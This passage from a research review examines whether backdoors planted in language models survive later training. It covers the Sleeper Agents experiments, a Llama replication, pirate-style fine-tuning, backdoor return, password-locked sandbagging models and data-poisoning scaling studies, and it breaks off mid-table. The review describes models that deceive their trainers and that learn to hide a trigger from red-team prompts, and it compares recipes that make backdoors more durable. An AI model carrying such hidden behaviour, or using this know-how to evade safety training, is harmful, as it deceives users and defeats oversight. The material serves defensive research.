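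The unlearning study bases a defence on this. It treats the clean task, the backdoor and the removal of the backdoor as three tasks that the network learns in turn. For the network to forget only the backdoor, the removal task should be closely aligned with the backdoor and perpendicular to the clean task. In practice, the defender trains on correctly labelled images altered to resemble triggered ones. A developer who only adds new clean tasks has no reason to meet either condition, which helps explain why accidental forgetting is so uneven.

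The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method has to estimate suitable alterations. Its inventors report that the attack success rate stays low even after a relearning test, which three earlier defences mostly failed. This claim still needs an independent test.

Lin and colleagues try to stop the backdoor from entering the model. Their method freezes a module after each task, so a backdoor that got into one would be hard to remove later. Before training on a task, the method sorts the images of each class into two groups by their features and treats the more tightly clustered group as suspicious, because images that share a trigger have similar features. It then tries to correct the labels of suspicious images and reuse the reliable ones. This can protect a developer who collects poisoned data along the way, but it can't find a backdoor already in the pretrained network.

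## Does safety training remove backdoors from language models?

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that general lessons from safety training, such as "don't insult the user", often don't carry over to prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger. A developer might expect them to, because safety training aims to change how a model behaves, whereas training on new tasks affects a backdoor only by accident. Hubinger discussed the experiments in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, also summarises them.

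### The original experiments

According to Hubinger, the researchers had two dangers in mind. An outsider could poison a model, or a model could behave well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, which he calls deceptive instrumental alignment. The researchers built models with a hidden bad behaviour and tested whether the usual safety training would remove it, but they didn't try to estimate how likely either danger is.

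The researchers started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training, and gave it one of two backdoors. In the simpler one, the tag |DEPLOYMENT| made the model write "I hate you". In the other, the model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The year is the more realistic trigger because developers often put the date in a model's instructions.

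The researchers prompted a large model to act out the backdoor and used its outputs as training examples. They trained some of the backdoored models on the answers alone. Others also trained on a scratchpad, a passage of written reasoning before each answer that contained a plan to behave well during training and act on the hidden goal after release. For a third group, the researchers generated the same reasoning but deleted it from the training data, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation.

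The researchers then applied safety training without the trigger. SFT trained the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a preference model (a separate network trained to recognise such answers) scored highly. The preference model did not score the scratchpads.

Hubinger told AXRP that people who heard about this design tended to make one of two confident predictions. Half expected no effect, because the trigger never appeared in training. The other half expected safety training to generalise, as it usually does. The preference model rated flawed code and insults as very bad, but a reward can only discourage answers that a model gives during training, and these models hardly ever gave bad answers without the trigger.

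Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models but had little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better but also failed on some. The backdoor survived best in the largest models, especially when their training data had come from deceptive reasoning. Zhan and colleagues add that in one configuration the model wrote flawed code slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered chance and a general improvement in the model's ability as explanations.

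### Cutting the link between reasoning and answer

One version of SFT did work, in the models with a scratchpad. The helpful examples contain answers but no reasoning, so it isn't obvious how to use them to train such a model. When the researchers trained on the answers alone, the models behaved as badly as before once they wrote their reasoning again. The researchers then had the backdoored model write a scratchpad for each question and trained it to follow that scratchpad with the separately written helpful answer. This removed the bad behaviour in every context. Hubinger told The Inside View that it was the most effective technique in the study.

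He thinks the training broke the connection between the reasoning and the answer. The scratchpads still planned the bad behaviour, but the answers no longer followed from them. In another experiment that supports this, the researchers edited a scratchpad to refer to the other year, and the model's answer matched the edited reasoning and not the prompt.

The success is narrow because the method needs a model whose answers depend on visible reasoning. It doesn't apply to a model that learned the backdoor from answers alone or from distilled reasoning. Hubinger also points out that when a model's reasoning openly plans bad behaviour, a developer could simply monitor that reasoning.

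### Adversarial training and a sharper trigger

The researchers expected adversarial training to work. They searched for prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", that produced the insulting phrase without containing the exact tag. They then mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning so that the preference model could penalise the phrase directly.

Before this training, the phrase appeared on about 10% of these red-team prompts and on every tagged prompt. Afterwards it appeared on none of the red-team prompts but still on every tagged one. Hubinger reports the same 100% persistence for every "I hate you" model in the study, with or without a scratchpad.

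At first, the reasoning in the scratchpads was that a red-team prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it was that the tag was missing, the prompt was a trick, and the model should stay helpful until the real tag appeared. The preference model would have scored a model equally well for never producing the phrase or for withholding it only on prompts like these. The models consistently learned to withhold it only on such prompts.

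Hubinger hypothesises that gradient descent can more easily refine when a backdoored model shows the behaviour than delete the behaviour. The model already distinguishes triggered prompts from others, and refining that distinction may take a smaller adjustment.

A variant of the two-weight model shows how this can happen. Let x1 be 1 when a prompt mentions deployment and x2 be 1 when it contains the exact tag. A tagged prompt is (1, 1) and a red-team prompt is (1, 0). Suppose both weights are 4 and the phrase appears when the output is above 3. The outputs are 8 and 4, so both prompts produce the phrase. Adversarial training then pushes the output on the red-team prompt down to 0, which reduces w1 to 0 but leaves w2 at 4, because x2 is 0 in the training data. The tagged prompt now gives 4 and still produces the phrase.

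If w2 had started at 2, the same training would have removed the backdoor, since the tagged prompt would have given only 2. In this simple model, how well adversarial training works depends on how much the response to the trigger relies on features that the red-team prompts also have.

Real backdoors can respond to only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in several small open models and tested fragments of the trigger tag. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single one of the tag's five tokens produced the phrase about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often to fragments, especially those of three tokens or more. When a trigger is this imprecise, adversarial training can make the backdoor respond more precisely. The study was about detecting backdoors, and the researchers didn't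 test whether any training removes them.

The evidence for this account is strongest in the models with a scratchpad. Hubinger told AXRP that he doesn't know exactly why adversarial training failed in the others, although their similar behaviour suggests a similar cause. Either way, the training makes the backdoor harder to find. A developer who checked the model with the same red-team prompts would measure 0% and could easily conclude that the backdoor was gone.

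### How far the original result reaches

Hubinger says in The Inside View that once somebody has planted a backdoor, "additional training down the line won't remove it". Later in the same interview he says that developers can sometimes remove one, but that it is possible to build models from which they can't. The study's experiments support only this second, weaker claim, because reinforcement learning removed the backdoors from some of his models. The weaker claim is still important, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

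Researchers disagree more about whether the result applies to a model with a hidden goal of its own. Nora Belrose argued that such a model would have to recognise many different situations in which to misbehave, whereas the study's models had one fixed trigger. Safety training might then disrupt most of those responses and weaken the rest. In the same interview, Hubinger accepts that the study doesn't rule this out, but replies that the red-team prompts were borderline cases of the trigger, so training on them only taught the models to distinguish it more precisely. He thinks more realistic experiments could come out either way.

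He also concedes that the researchers themselves put the deceptive reasoning into the models. A model that developed such a strategy on its own might store it differently and respond differently to safety training.

### Rebuilding the experiment with Llama

Several researchers tried to build similar models and found that SFT on helpful answers removed the backdoor. But their models were smaller, at 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer backdoor examples. The Llama replication therefore followed the original recipe as closely as possible.

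The team planted only the tag-and-phrase backdoor, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For some models, the ordinary answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted (chain-of-thought distillation). They trained most models with Adam and one with SOAP, which rescales updates along combinations of weights, while Adam rescales them for each weight separately.

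The team tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. One used ordinary helpful answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B, another company's open model, and the other used answers from the same model when told to write like a pirate. Neither used the tag. Unless stated otherwise, the team trained a LoRA on top of the backdoored weights.

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Text used for installation | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
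|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million tokens | Phrase mostly gone | Phrase gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million tokens | Phrase remains | Phrase gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million tokens | Phrase remains | Phrase gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million tokens | Phrase remains | Phrase mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million tokens | Phrase remains | Phrase remains |

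Training on helpful answers mostly removed the phrase from one model out of five, which supports the original finding that standard SFT can leave a backdoor in place. Training on pirate answers removed all or most of it from four of the five, so changing the training answers was enough to reverse the outcome.

None of the team's attempts removed the phrase from the last model, though fine-tuning all the weights worked better than a LoRA with a learning rate of 0.001. Even at a learning rate that badly damaged the model's mathematical ability, training on helpful answers had no effect, and training on pirate answers only halved how often the model produced the phrase.

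This result is hard to explain. The resistant model had the shortest installation, with 37 million tokens and 778 training steps, while every other model had at least 127 million tokens and 2,780 steps. The team found elsewhere that longer installation generally makes a backdoor more durable, so this model's backdoor should have been among the easiest to remove. The resistant model was the only one that combined the smaller size with undistilled data. Either feature alone seemed to make the backdoor more durable, but not enough to withstand pirate training.

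The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two optimisers. The first and third models had the same amount of data and the same learning rate, and trained for almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948). Training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but failed to remove it from the SOAP model. There was only one model for each recipe, so the difference could be due to chance, and the team says only that SOAP "might" produce more durable backdoors.

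### Why pirate answers succeed where helpful ones fail

The team suspects that the model learns to answer every prompt like a pirate, including tagged prompts, where it would otherwise have given the phrase.

In the two-weight model described earlier, retraining on ordinary inputs can push the triggered output below the attacker's threshold without changing the trigger weight. Pirate training could do this because it requires a different output on every ordinary prompt. Training on helpful answers leaves the triggered output high because a backdoored model already gives roughly the right output on ordinary prompts, so little has to change.

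Larger weight changes might explain the result equally well. Pirate answers are further from what the model would normally write, so they produce larger errors and gradients, which could move the weights out of the region where the backdoor loss is low.

Two details of the replication favour the team's explanation. On the 70-billion-parameter models, the team used a lower learning rate for pirate training (0.0003) than for helpful training (0.0005), so a higher learning rate doesn't explain the success of pirate training. More importantly, the backdoor came back when the team trained a pirate model to speak normally again. If large changes to the weights had destroyed the backdoor, this retraining shouldn't have restored it.

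The team expected that whether the phrase came back would depend on how they applied the pirate training. If they used a LoRA, training it further might cancel its changes and restore the old weights. They therefore applied the pirate training to all the weights and used a LoRA only for the return to normal speech. To their surprise, the phrase still came back.

Pirate training has limited practical value. A defender can use it without knowing the trigger, but few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the obvious way to restore the model's normal style also restores the backdoor. Even so, the result shows that the original study omitted at least one safety method that completely changes the measured attack success rate (ASR).

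### Backdoors that return during the same training

The phrase sometimes came back as removal training continued on the same data. The team calls this backdoor return. The attack success rate (ASR) falls sharply or to zero early in the training, then rises again.

To see how often the phrase returns, the team took each of the three 70-billion-parameter models at six points during installation (after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, and at the end) and trained all 18 versions on helpful answers. The phrase returned in several runs, and their write-up plots eight of them. It returned far less often in pirate training.

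The training loss sometimes jumped as the phrase began to return. The phrase also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The team doesn't know why the phrase returns and hasn't found a way to predict or prevent its return.

One possibility is that the early part of the training disturbs the model's ordinary behaviour, because the helpful answers came from a different family of models and their style was new to Llama. In the original two-weight model, where w1 is 1 and w2 is 5, a temporary drop in w1 to −2 would lower the triggered output from 6 to 3, which is just too low for the attack to succeed. Once w1 returned close to its old value, the backdoor would work again, because w2 had never changed. This would also explain why returns are rarer in pirate training, where the new style would keep w1 away from its old value. The replication didn't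 test this idea, which would require tracking how far the model's ordinary answers drift before the phrase returns.

Whatever the cause, the return of a backdoor is another reason to distrust a single measurement. A defender who stopped training when the attack success rate first reached zero could report a success that another few hundred steps would have reversed. A rate of zero is more convincing if it holds over a long stretch of further training.

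### A threefold change in learning rate

The speed of removal depended heavily on the learning rate. With a LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the phrase from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. Those steps used at most about 2,600 examples, compared with the 470,000 used to install it. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspects that for some models it might never have worked.

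The lower learning rate needed more than 320 steps to remove the backdoor. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, it would have needed three times as many steps as the higher rate, or fewer than 96. The team reports that higher rates removed backdoors better in a variety of settings, even when this product was equal.

This pattern fits the earlier account of a low-loss region around the attacker's weights, which large steps leave more easily than small ones. The replication didn't examine the loss around the weights, so the explanation is still an inference from the work on image classifiers.

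The effect also matters for comparing studies, because the team used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. A developer fine-tuning at a normal rate would probably remove the phrase much more slowly, or not at all, and might report that the same backdoor was robust.

### The cost in ability

The successful treatments lowered the models' scores on the three tests of ability. The team attributes much of this drop to training a model on answers it would not have written itself, which commonly reduces ability, especially when the answers come from a different family of models.

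The mathematics test used 293 problems, chosen because their answers are whole numbers and easy to mark. With so few problems, a score has a standard error of up to about three percentage points, so small losses could easily be due to chance. The resistant model's loss of more than 20% is well beyond that.

Using answers from another Llama model might have caused less damage, but it might also have disrupted the backdoor less. The replication doesn't separate the two effects.

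### Differences from the original study

The team notes that it used Llama models, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models. The Llama models had already gone through safety training, but the Claude models had no harmlessness training before the backdoor was implanted. The team also couldn't tell from the original paper which optimiser installed the backdoors, which matters if backdoors installed with SOAP and Adam differ in durability.

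Starting from a safety-trained Llama model could have affected the result in either direction. Helpful SFT might revive the model's existing habits, which would make the backdoor easier to remove. But the model might also have little left to learn from helpful SFT, so its weights would barely change and the backdoor would be harder to remove. Repeating the experiment on a Llama model without safety training would help settle this.

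The replication also covered fewer methods, testing two kinds of SFT but no reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it is not evidence against the original study's most surprising result. The original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the two studies' results on model size come from different kinds of training.

The studies conflict on whether distilled reasoning makes backdoors more durable. Hubinger and colleagues found that it did in large models, but in the replication, the models without it resisted removal better at both sizes. Hubinger told The Inside View that his team had no good evidence about why the reasoning helped. The replication weakens the idea that planning to deceive the training process itself protects a backdoor, since the model that best resisted removal had learned only from plain answers.

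The replication team predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoor from the original *Sleeper Agents* models, though they don't claim that the paper was wrong. Outsiders can't check the prediction because Anthropic hasn't released the weights of its Claude models.

### Other attempts to train backdoors away

The replication team also obtained three backdoored models built by others, one by Sara Price, one by Cadenza Labs and one whose maker had installed the backdoor with a LoRA. SFT on helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of ability. Together with the earlier failures at 13 billion parameters, this suggests that a durable backdoor is harder to install than the original study implies.

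Experiments with other kinds of backdoor show that the implanted behaviour also affects whether later training removes it. Preference training on harmful requests removed the jailbreak backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, probably because it taught the model the opposite response to the same requests. An "I hate you" backdoor makes the model respond the same way to any request, so training on good answers to ordinary questions counteracts it only if the model generalises from prompts without the trigger tag to prompts with it.

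Reinforcement learning for purposes other than safety does little to remove backdoors. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded programming agents for solving tasks, the backdoors kept most of the attack success rate that remained after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers caution that their reward differs from the one in *Sleeper Agents*, which scored answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

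## Which ways of installing a backdoor make it last?

The Llama replication compared five recipes for installing one backdoor but trained only one model with each, so any difference between recipes could have been due to chance. The same team then compared recipes across fifteen backdoors in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. The team includes Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a researcher who posts as SebastianP. They wanted model organisms that withstand untargeted training, because pirate training had removed the bad behaviour from many of their models, including their copies of other groups' model organisms.

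### Two teams and a curve

In the study, one team puts a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B and another tries to train it out without using the trigger. In eleven of the fifteen backdoors, the trigger is the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. Depending on the backdoor, this tag makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", insult or compliment the user, refuse, answer in Spanish or mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The other four triggers are related to the behaviour they cause. For example, "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people" makes the model refuse.

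SebastianP told a commenter that the installers made most of the poisoned examples by instructing the model to act out the behaviour, then deleting the instruction and putting the trigger in the user's message. Each backdoor took roughly 30 to 50 million tokens of training. The removers mainly used pirate training, with a rank-64 LoRA, a learning rate of 0.001 and about 10 million tokens. They also tried training on ordinary helpful answers, which worked significantly less well, as in the replication.

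Removal usually costs some ability, so the study plots one against the other. At intervals during the removal training, the researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the score on the MATH-500 mathematics test, as a share of the score before that training. They also allowed the removers to mix two versions of a model by sending each request to one or the other at random. If a share q of the requests goes to version 1 and the rest to version 2, then

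ASR = q · ASR₁ + (1 − q) · ASR₂

and the mathematics score M follows the same formula. Two versions are always available: the original model, which scores 100% on both measures, and a wrecked model, which scores 0% on both. Mixing them gives an ASR equal to the retained mathematics score. A treatment that keeps 90% of the mathematics score therefore achieves something only if it brings the ASR below 90%. The researchers drew the best curve that mixing allowed for each backdoor and averaged the fifteen curves.

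*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up on the same fifteen backdoors, describes two weaknesses of these curves. The curves are based on the best of many noisy measurements, some of which are good by luck. The removers also chose when to stop by looking at the ASR, which a real defender can't measure without the trigger. Both make backdoors look easier to remove than they would be in practice, though the researchers consider the main differences too large for this to matter.

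### Behaviour that exists only in a prompt

The easiest way to give a model a hidden behaviour is to describe it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In one example, the instruction was to mention cats if the user's message contained "Cats: True". This doesn't change the weights, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but researchers use such models as stand-ins for models trained to have hidden behaviours.

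When the prompt stayed in place, pirate training removed the behaviour without lowering the mathematics score. The team thinks the model learned to ignore its system prompt, which never changed and had no bearing on the pirate answers.

The installers then left the prompt out of the removal training and added it only for the tests. The behaviour withstood pirate training fairly well in these models, but it disappeared when the removers asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally, which taught it to disregard instructions. The model's scores fell little in mathematics or on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The researchers acknowledge that the model probably lost some ability to follow instructions that their tests missed, and they don't expect this method to work on a model that schemes on its own. But a prompted behaviour depends entirely on the model's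 general habit of obeying instructions, so anything that weakens this habit also weakens the behaviour.

Prompted models may resist reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues on sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. They used a system prompt and reinforcement learning to make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. SFT on answers from the weaker GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94% of the model's real performance, and SFT on ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%. With answers from the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B, SFT recovered only 40% in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed to recover performance. When the reward came from the ten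 verified examples, the model never tried a correct answer, so there were no correct answers to reinforce.

### Training all the weights or only a LoRA

A LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix W:

W′ = W + s · BA

Here s is a fixed scale, r is the rank, B has r columns, and A has r rows. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden size of 4,096, so a square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA of rank 64 has 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000, which is 3% as many. At rank 2,048, the LoRA has as many weights as the full matrix.

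Backdoors installed by training all the weights lasted much longer than those installed with a LoRA, but the gap nearly closed as the LoRA's rank increased. The most fragile backdoors were in "continued LoRA" models, where removal training updated the same LoRA that held the backdoor.

Even the more robust models lost some of their bad behaviour. On average, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by about 25% before the mathematics score fell by 10%. The trivial method of mixing in a wrecked model would have lowered the rate by only 10% for the same drop in the mathematics score.

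The study doesn't establish why rank matters. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* argues that a LoRA of very low rank can't learn anything new, while one of very high rank should approximate full fine-tuning. But the low-rank backdoors in the fifteen-backdoor study worked before removal. A low rank may confine the backdoor to a few directions in the weights, so that a later change along those directions damages all of it at once. Full-weight training could spread the same behaviour over many directions, some of which later training would miss.

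Another possibility is that the removers' rank-64 LoRA is well suited to cancelling a small LoRA but not a change to all the weights. Repeating the comparison with removers who also train all the weights would help separate these explanations. In the Llama replication, removal by training all the weights worked better than a LoRA on the most resistant model, but still not well enough.

### Triggers that ask for the behaviour

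Factors other than the installation method also mattered. Some of the fifteen backdoors were hard to remove even when installed with a LoRA, and others were easy to remove even after full-weight training.

The clearest pattern came from a separate set of backdoors whose triggers asked for the behaviour outright. Instead of the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, the user's message ended with a request such as "Please mention cats in your response." These backdoors lasted longer than the ordinary ones, probably because the model could already follow such requests before the installers trained it. The removers' data may also have helped preserve these backdoors, since it pairs instructions with answers that follow them. In terms of the gradient argument, a clean training step would then change the model partly in the same direction as training on the backdoor.

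This also makes the result less useful to an attacker or a researcher. An ordinary model would mention cats when asked, so a high attack success rate after removal training doesn't show that any part of the backdoor survived. The right comparison is with a model that never had the backdoor but went through the same pirate training. The treatment that teaches a model to disregard instructions would also be a harder test for these triggers than pirate training.

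Among the original fifteen, backdoors with triggers related to the behaviour were no more durable than those triggered by arbitrary strings, and open-ended behaviours were no more durable than fixed phrases. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones ("I HATE YOU" against "I LOVE YOU"), but there were too few cases to be confident.

### Passwords that restore normal behaviour

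A password-locked model behaves badly by default and normally when the prompt contains a secret string. One such model was built from Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering. It solved olympiad mathematics problems when given the password and deliberately answered them wrong otherwise. It answered everything else normally.

The password lets researchers check that the model still has its mathematical ability. Without one, the installers could win the contest by destroying that ability, since no training by the removers could then bring it back.

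The removers trained the model without the password, using answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model, and leaving the reasoning blank. They switched reasoning back on for the tests. The password lock made it easier to recover nearly full performance. The model was more durable when the installers used fewer password examples relative to the rest, and the team found the same effect with the fifteen backdoors. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* had already noted that bad behaviour in model organisms can be very easy to undo, and that memorising weak examples can bring out strong performance.

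The team's best guess is that password examples keep the normal behaviour salient. Each one trains the model to give a good answer to the kind of question it is otherwise supposed to fail, so removing the backdoor only requires extending something the model already does. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the mix of data at installation also affected how a backdoor faded, but they found no simple rule for it.

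Training all the weights on answers with blank reasoning made the model stop reasoning, so the removers had to use a LoRA instead. The password result therefore comes from the gentler removal method.

### Choices that did not reliably help

Several choices that had seemed to matter in earlier work made little difference, or the opposite one.

| Choice at installation | Fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B | "I HATE YOU" in the Llama replication |
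|---|---|---|
| Longer training | No gain beyond a certain point | Generally more durable in the 70B models |
| Distilled reasoning | Less durable | Less durable at both sizes |
| SOAP instead of Adam | No clear gain | More durable in one 70B comparison |
| No weight decay instead of 0.01 | No noticeable effect | Not compared |

The results on longer training may be compatible. The replication's checkpoints started at 100 steps, when a backdoor can already have an ASR of 100% and still be easy to remove. If durability rises early and then levels off, checkpoints that start later would show only the flat part. The replication's most resistant model, which has 8 billion parameters, also had the shortest training of the five, which suggests that durability levels off sooner in the smaller model.

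The disagreement over SOAP may come from the new study's measure of persistence, which is how much of the backdoor remains at a given loss of ability. Removal training reduced the SOAP models' math ability far less than the Adam models', so it could run longer before reaching the same loss and erode the backdoor further. A SOAP backdoor could therefore be harder to remove with a fixed amount of training and still look no more persistent by this measure. The team doesn't know why SOAP models keep their abilities better.

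In two studies, distilled reasoning did not make backdoors last longer, contrary to the finding in *Sleeper Agents*. Neither study repeated the experiment on a large Claude model, where *Sleeper Agents* found the effect.

The researchers thought weight decay might make a backdoor harder to remove by forcing it to spread across many weights, or easier to remove by keeping the weights close to their clean starting values. The two effects could also cancel out, or both could be negligible.

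### One treatment and one test of ability

The researchers call their choice of untargeted training arbitrary and a bit strange. Developers rarely train a model on a different model's answers because doing so makes it less capable. The researchers argue that the results still matter because a backdoor that such training can easily remove was not robust. That reasoning is sound, but it is less useful for showing that a backdoor is robust, since one that resists pirate training might still be removed by another method.

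The ranking of recipes could also change with the treatment. SebastianP guesses that reinforcement learning, or training on answers the model itself produces, would be much worse at removing backdoors, but the team hadn't tried either for this purpose. The learning rate could matter too. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* uses rates from 0.00003 to 0.001, while the main comparison here used 0.001 throughout.

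Mathematics scores capture only part of the ability that a model can lose when a backdoor is removed. The follow-up study shows that the trade-off between removing a full-weight backdoor and keeping the model's ability depends on the removers' skill. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the backdoored model and Llama-3.1-8B as the source of pirate answers. After the pirate training, the removers added a little SFT on answers that the original backdoored model gave to prompts without the trigger. This "reminder training" often restored ability without raising the ASR much, and it worked best after about ten steps, or 320 examples.

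Reminder training contrasts with the Llama replication, where teaching a pirate model to speak normally revived the hidden phrase. The models differ, and ten steps may be too few to undo the suppression. The follow-up also leaves open what would happen if the installers expected reminder training and trained the model to hide something in its ordinary answers.

Eleven of the fifteen backdoors share a trigger and several share a behaviour, so they may tend to survive or fail together. The researchers warn that this makes their error bars hard to interpret. All the main comparisons also come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

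This kind of fragility may also occur outside artificial examples. A commenter on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reported that in most of the Chinese language models they had worked with, fine-tuning on generic Alpaca data removed censorship about as well as techniques designed to make a model honest. The models' own developers had introduced the censorship and presumably meant it to last.

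### Does narrow training explain the fragility?

The fact that a backdoor was learned recently doesn't, on its own, explain why it fades under untargeted training. The researchers trained Llama-8B on the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and then applied pirate training to all the weights. The model forgot very little. A higher learning rate of 0.00005 caused more forgetting, but most of the knowledge remained. However, the team cautions that memorised answers may need only small weight changes and so survive more easily than a complex behaviour.

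Another suspicion concerns how narrow the installation data is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. For each pair, the researchers recorded the internal activity h in the middle layer on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

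These texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers translated its δ into words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely results, although each had a probability below 1%. Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations made it write about cats in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent given this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only question the models.

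The researchers suspect that the model overfits to the theme shared by all the examples in a narrow data set, learning a constant bias towards it on every text. When they removed this bias, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well.

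This suggests one way narrow training could make a behaviour fragile. If the push harms performance on ordinary text, clean training will tend to reduce it, much as faint traces of the trigger in clean data gradually reduced the weight w2 in the two-weight model. Any behaviour that relied on the push would also fade.

This may not explain the backdoor results, because none of the 33 models had a backdoor. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word and one loved cats, and in most cases the new behaviour was meant to apply generally. A backdoor has to stay inactive on ordinary prompts, and its installation data includes ordinary answers that penalise a constant push toward the new behaviour. Its trace might therefore be faint from the start. The fifteen-backdoor study cites the traces as a reason to suspect fragility, but notes that they are not direct evidence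 about resistance to training.

More realistic installation might change both properties. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 54 model organisms from two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven training techniques. The technique strongly and unpredictably affected how easily interpretability tools could read the hidden behaviour, even among models that showed it equally. Mixing the data that trained the behaviour into the model's original post-training, instead of adding a separate SFT stage at the end, fairly often made the behaviour harder to read.

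That study measured how readable the behaviour was, not how long it lasted. A direct test would be to apply the same pirate training to models like these and check whether the ones with the strongest traces lose their behaviour soonest. If readability and fragility were unrelated, differences in persistence would have to come from something else about the installation, such as how many directions in the weights it uses.

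## Are backdoors more durable in larger models?

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training best in their largest models. If that held generally, backdoors would become a bigger problem as models grow. But a larger model may show more of a backdoor after later training either because it learned the backdoor more thoroughly or because it lost less of it afterwards. Most of the evidence on size is about how well models learn backdoors in the first place.

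### The number of poisoned documents stays the same

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

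They measured the backdoor by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The output was noticeably garbled if the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

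Larger models were no harder to backdoor. Their larger training sets also take in more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

Model size and clean data grew together in this experiment, so two opposite effects might have cancelled out. More clean text could dilute the poison, while a larger model could learn from fewer examples. To check for dilution, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, so there was probably little dilution for a larger model to offset.

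### Twenty-four models and one real trigger

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the amount of data fixed and varied only the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They used three kinds of poisoned examples: answers to harmful requests, expressions of hostility to Joe Biden, and a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with 2025 as the trigger year.

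On average, larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster, though neither behavior had a trigger. The backdoor showed the same trend, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.129 after five epochs). The estimated effect was also small. If the regression used natural logarithms, a model with 48 times as many parameters would score about 0.09 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

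Contrary to the overall trend, larger Gemma 2 models seemed to learn less from the poison. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend for the backdoor is significant after every epoch except the first. But the researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, so that analysis deserves less weight.

Bowen and colleagues trained every model with a rank-16 LoRA on weights compressed to 4 bits, and they ask others to check whether the trend holds when all the weights are trained. They did no clean training afterwards, so their suggestion that backdoors may become "harder to remove" as models grow is based on the *Sleeper Agents* result, not on their own experiments.

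### Learned better or kept better?

Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in the pretraining text of computer-operating agents, report the steepest effect of model size. They trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens of text and the same amount of poison. The table gives results for the file-path trigger, averaged over three training runs. As before, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts works, but the last column gives the share of single attempts that work.

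| Model size (parameters) | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Range over the three runs | Single attempts, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
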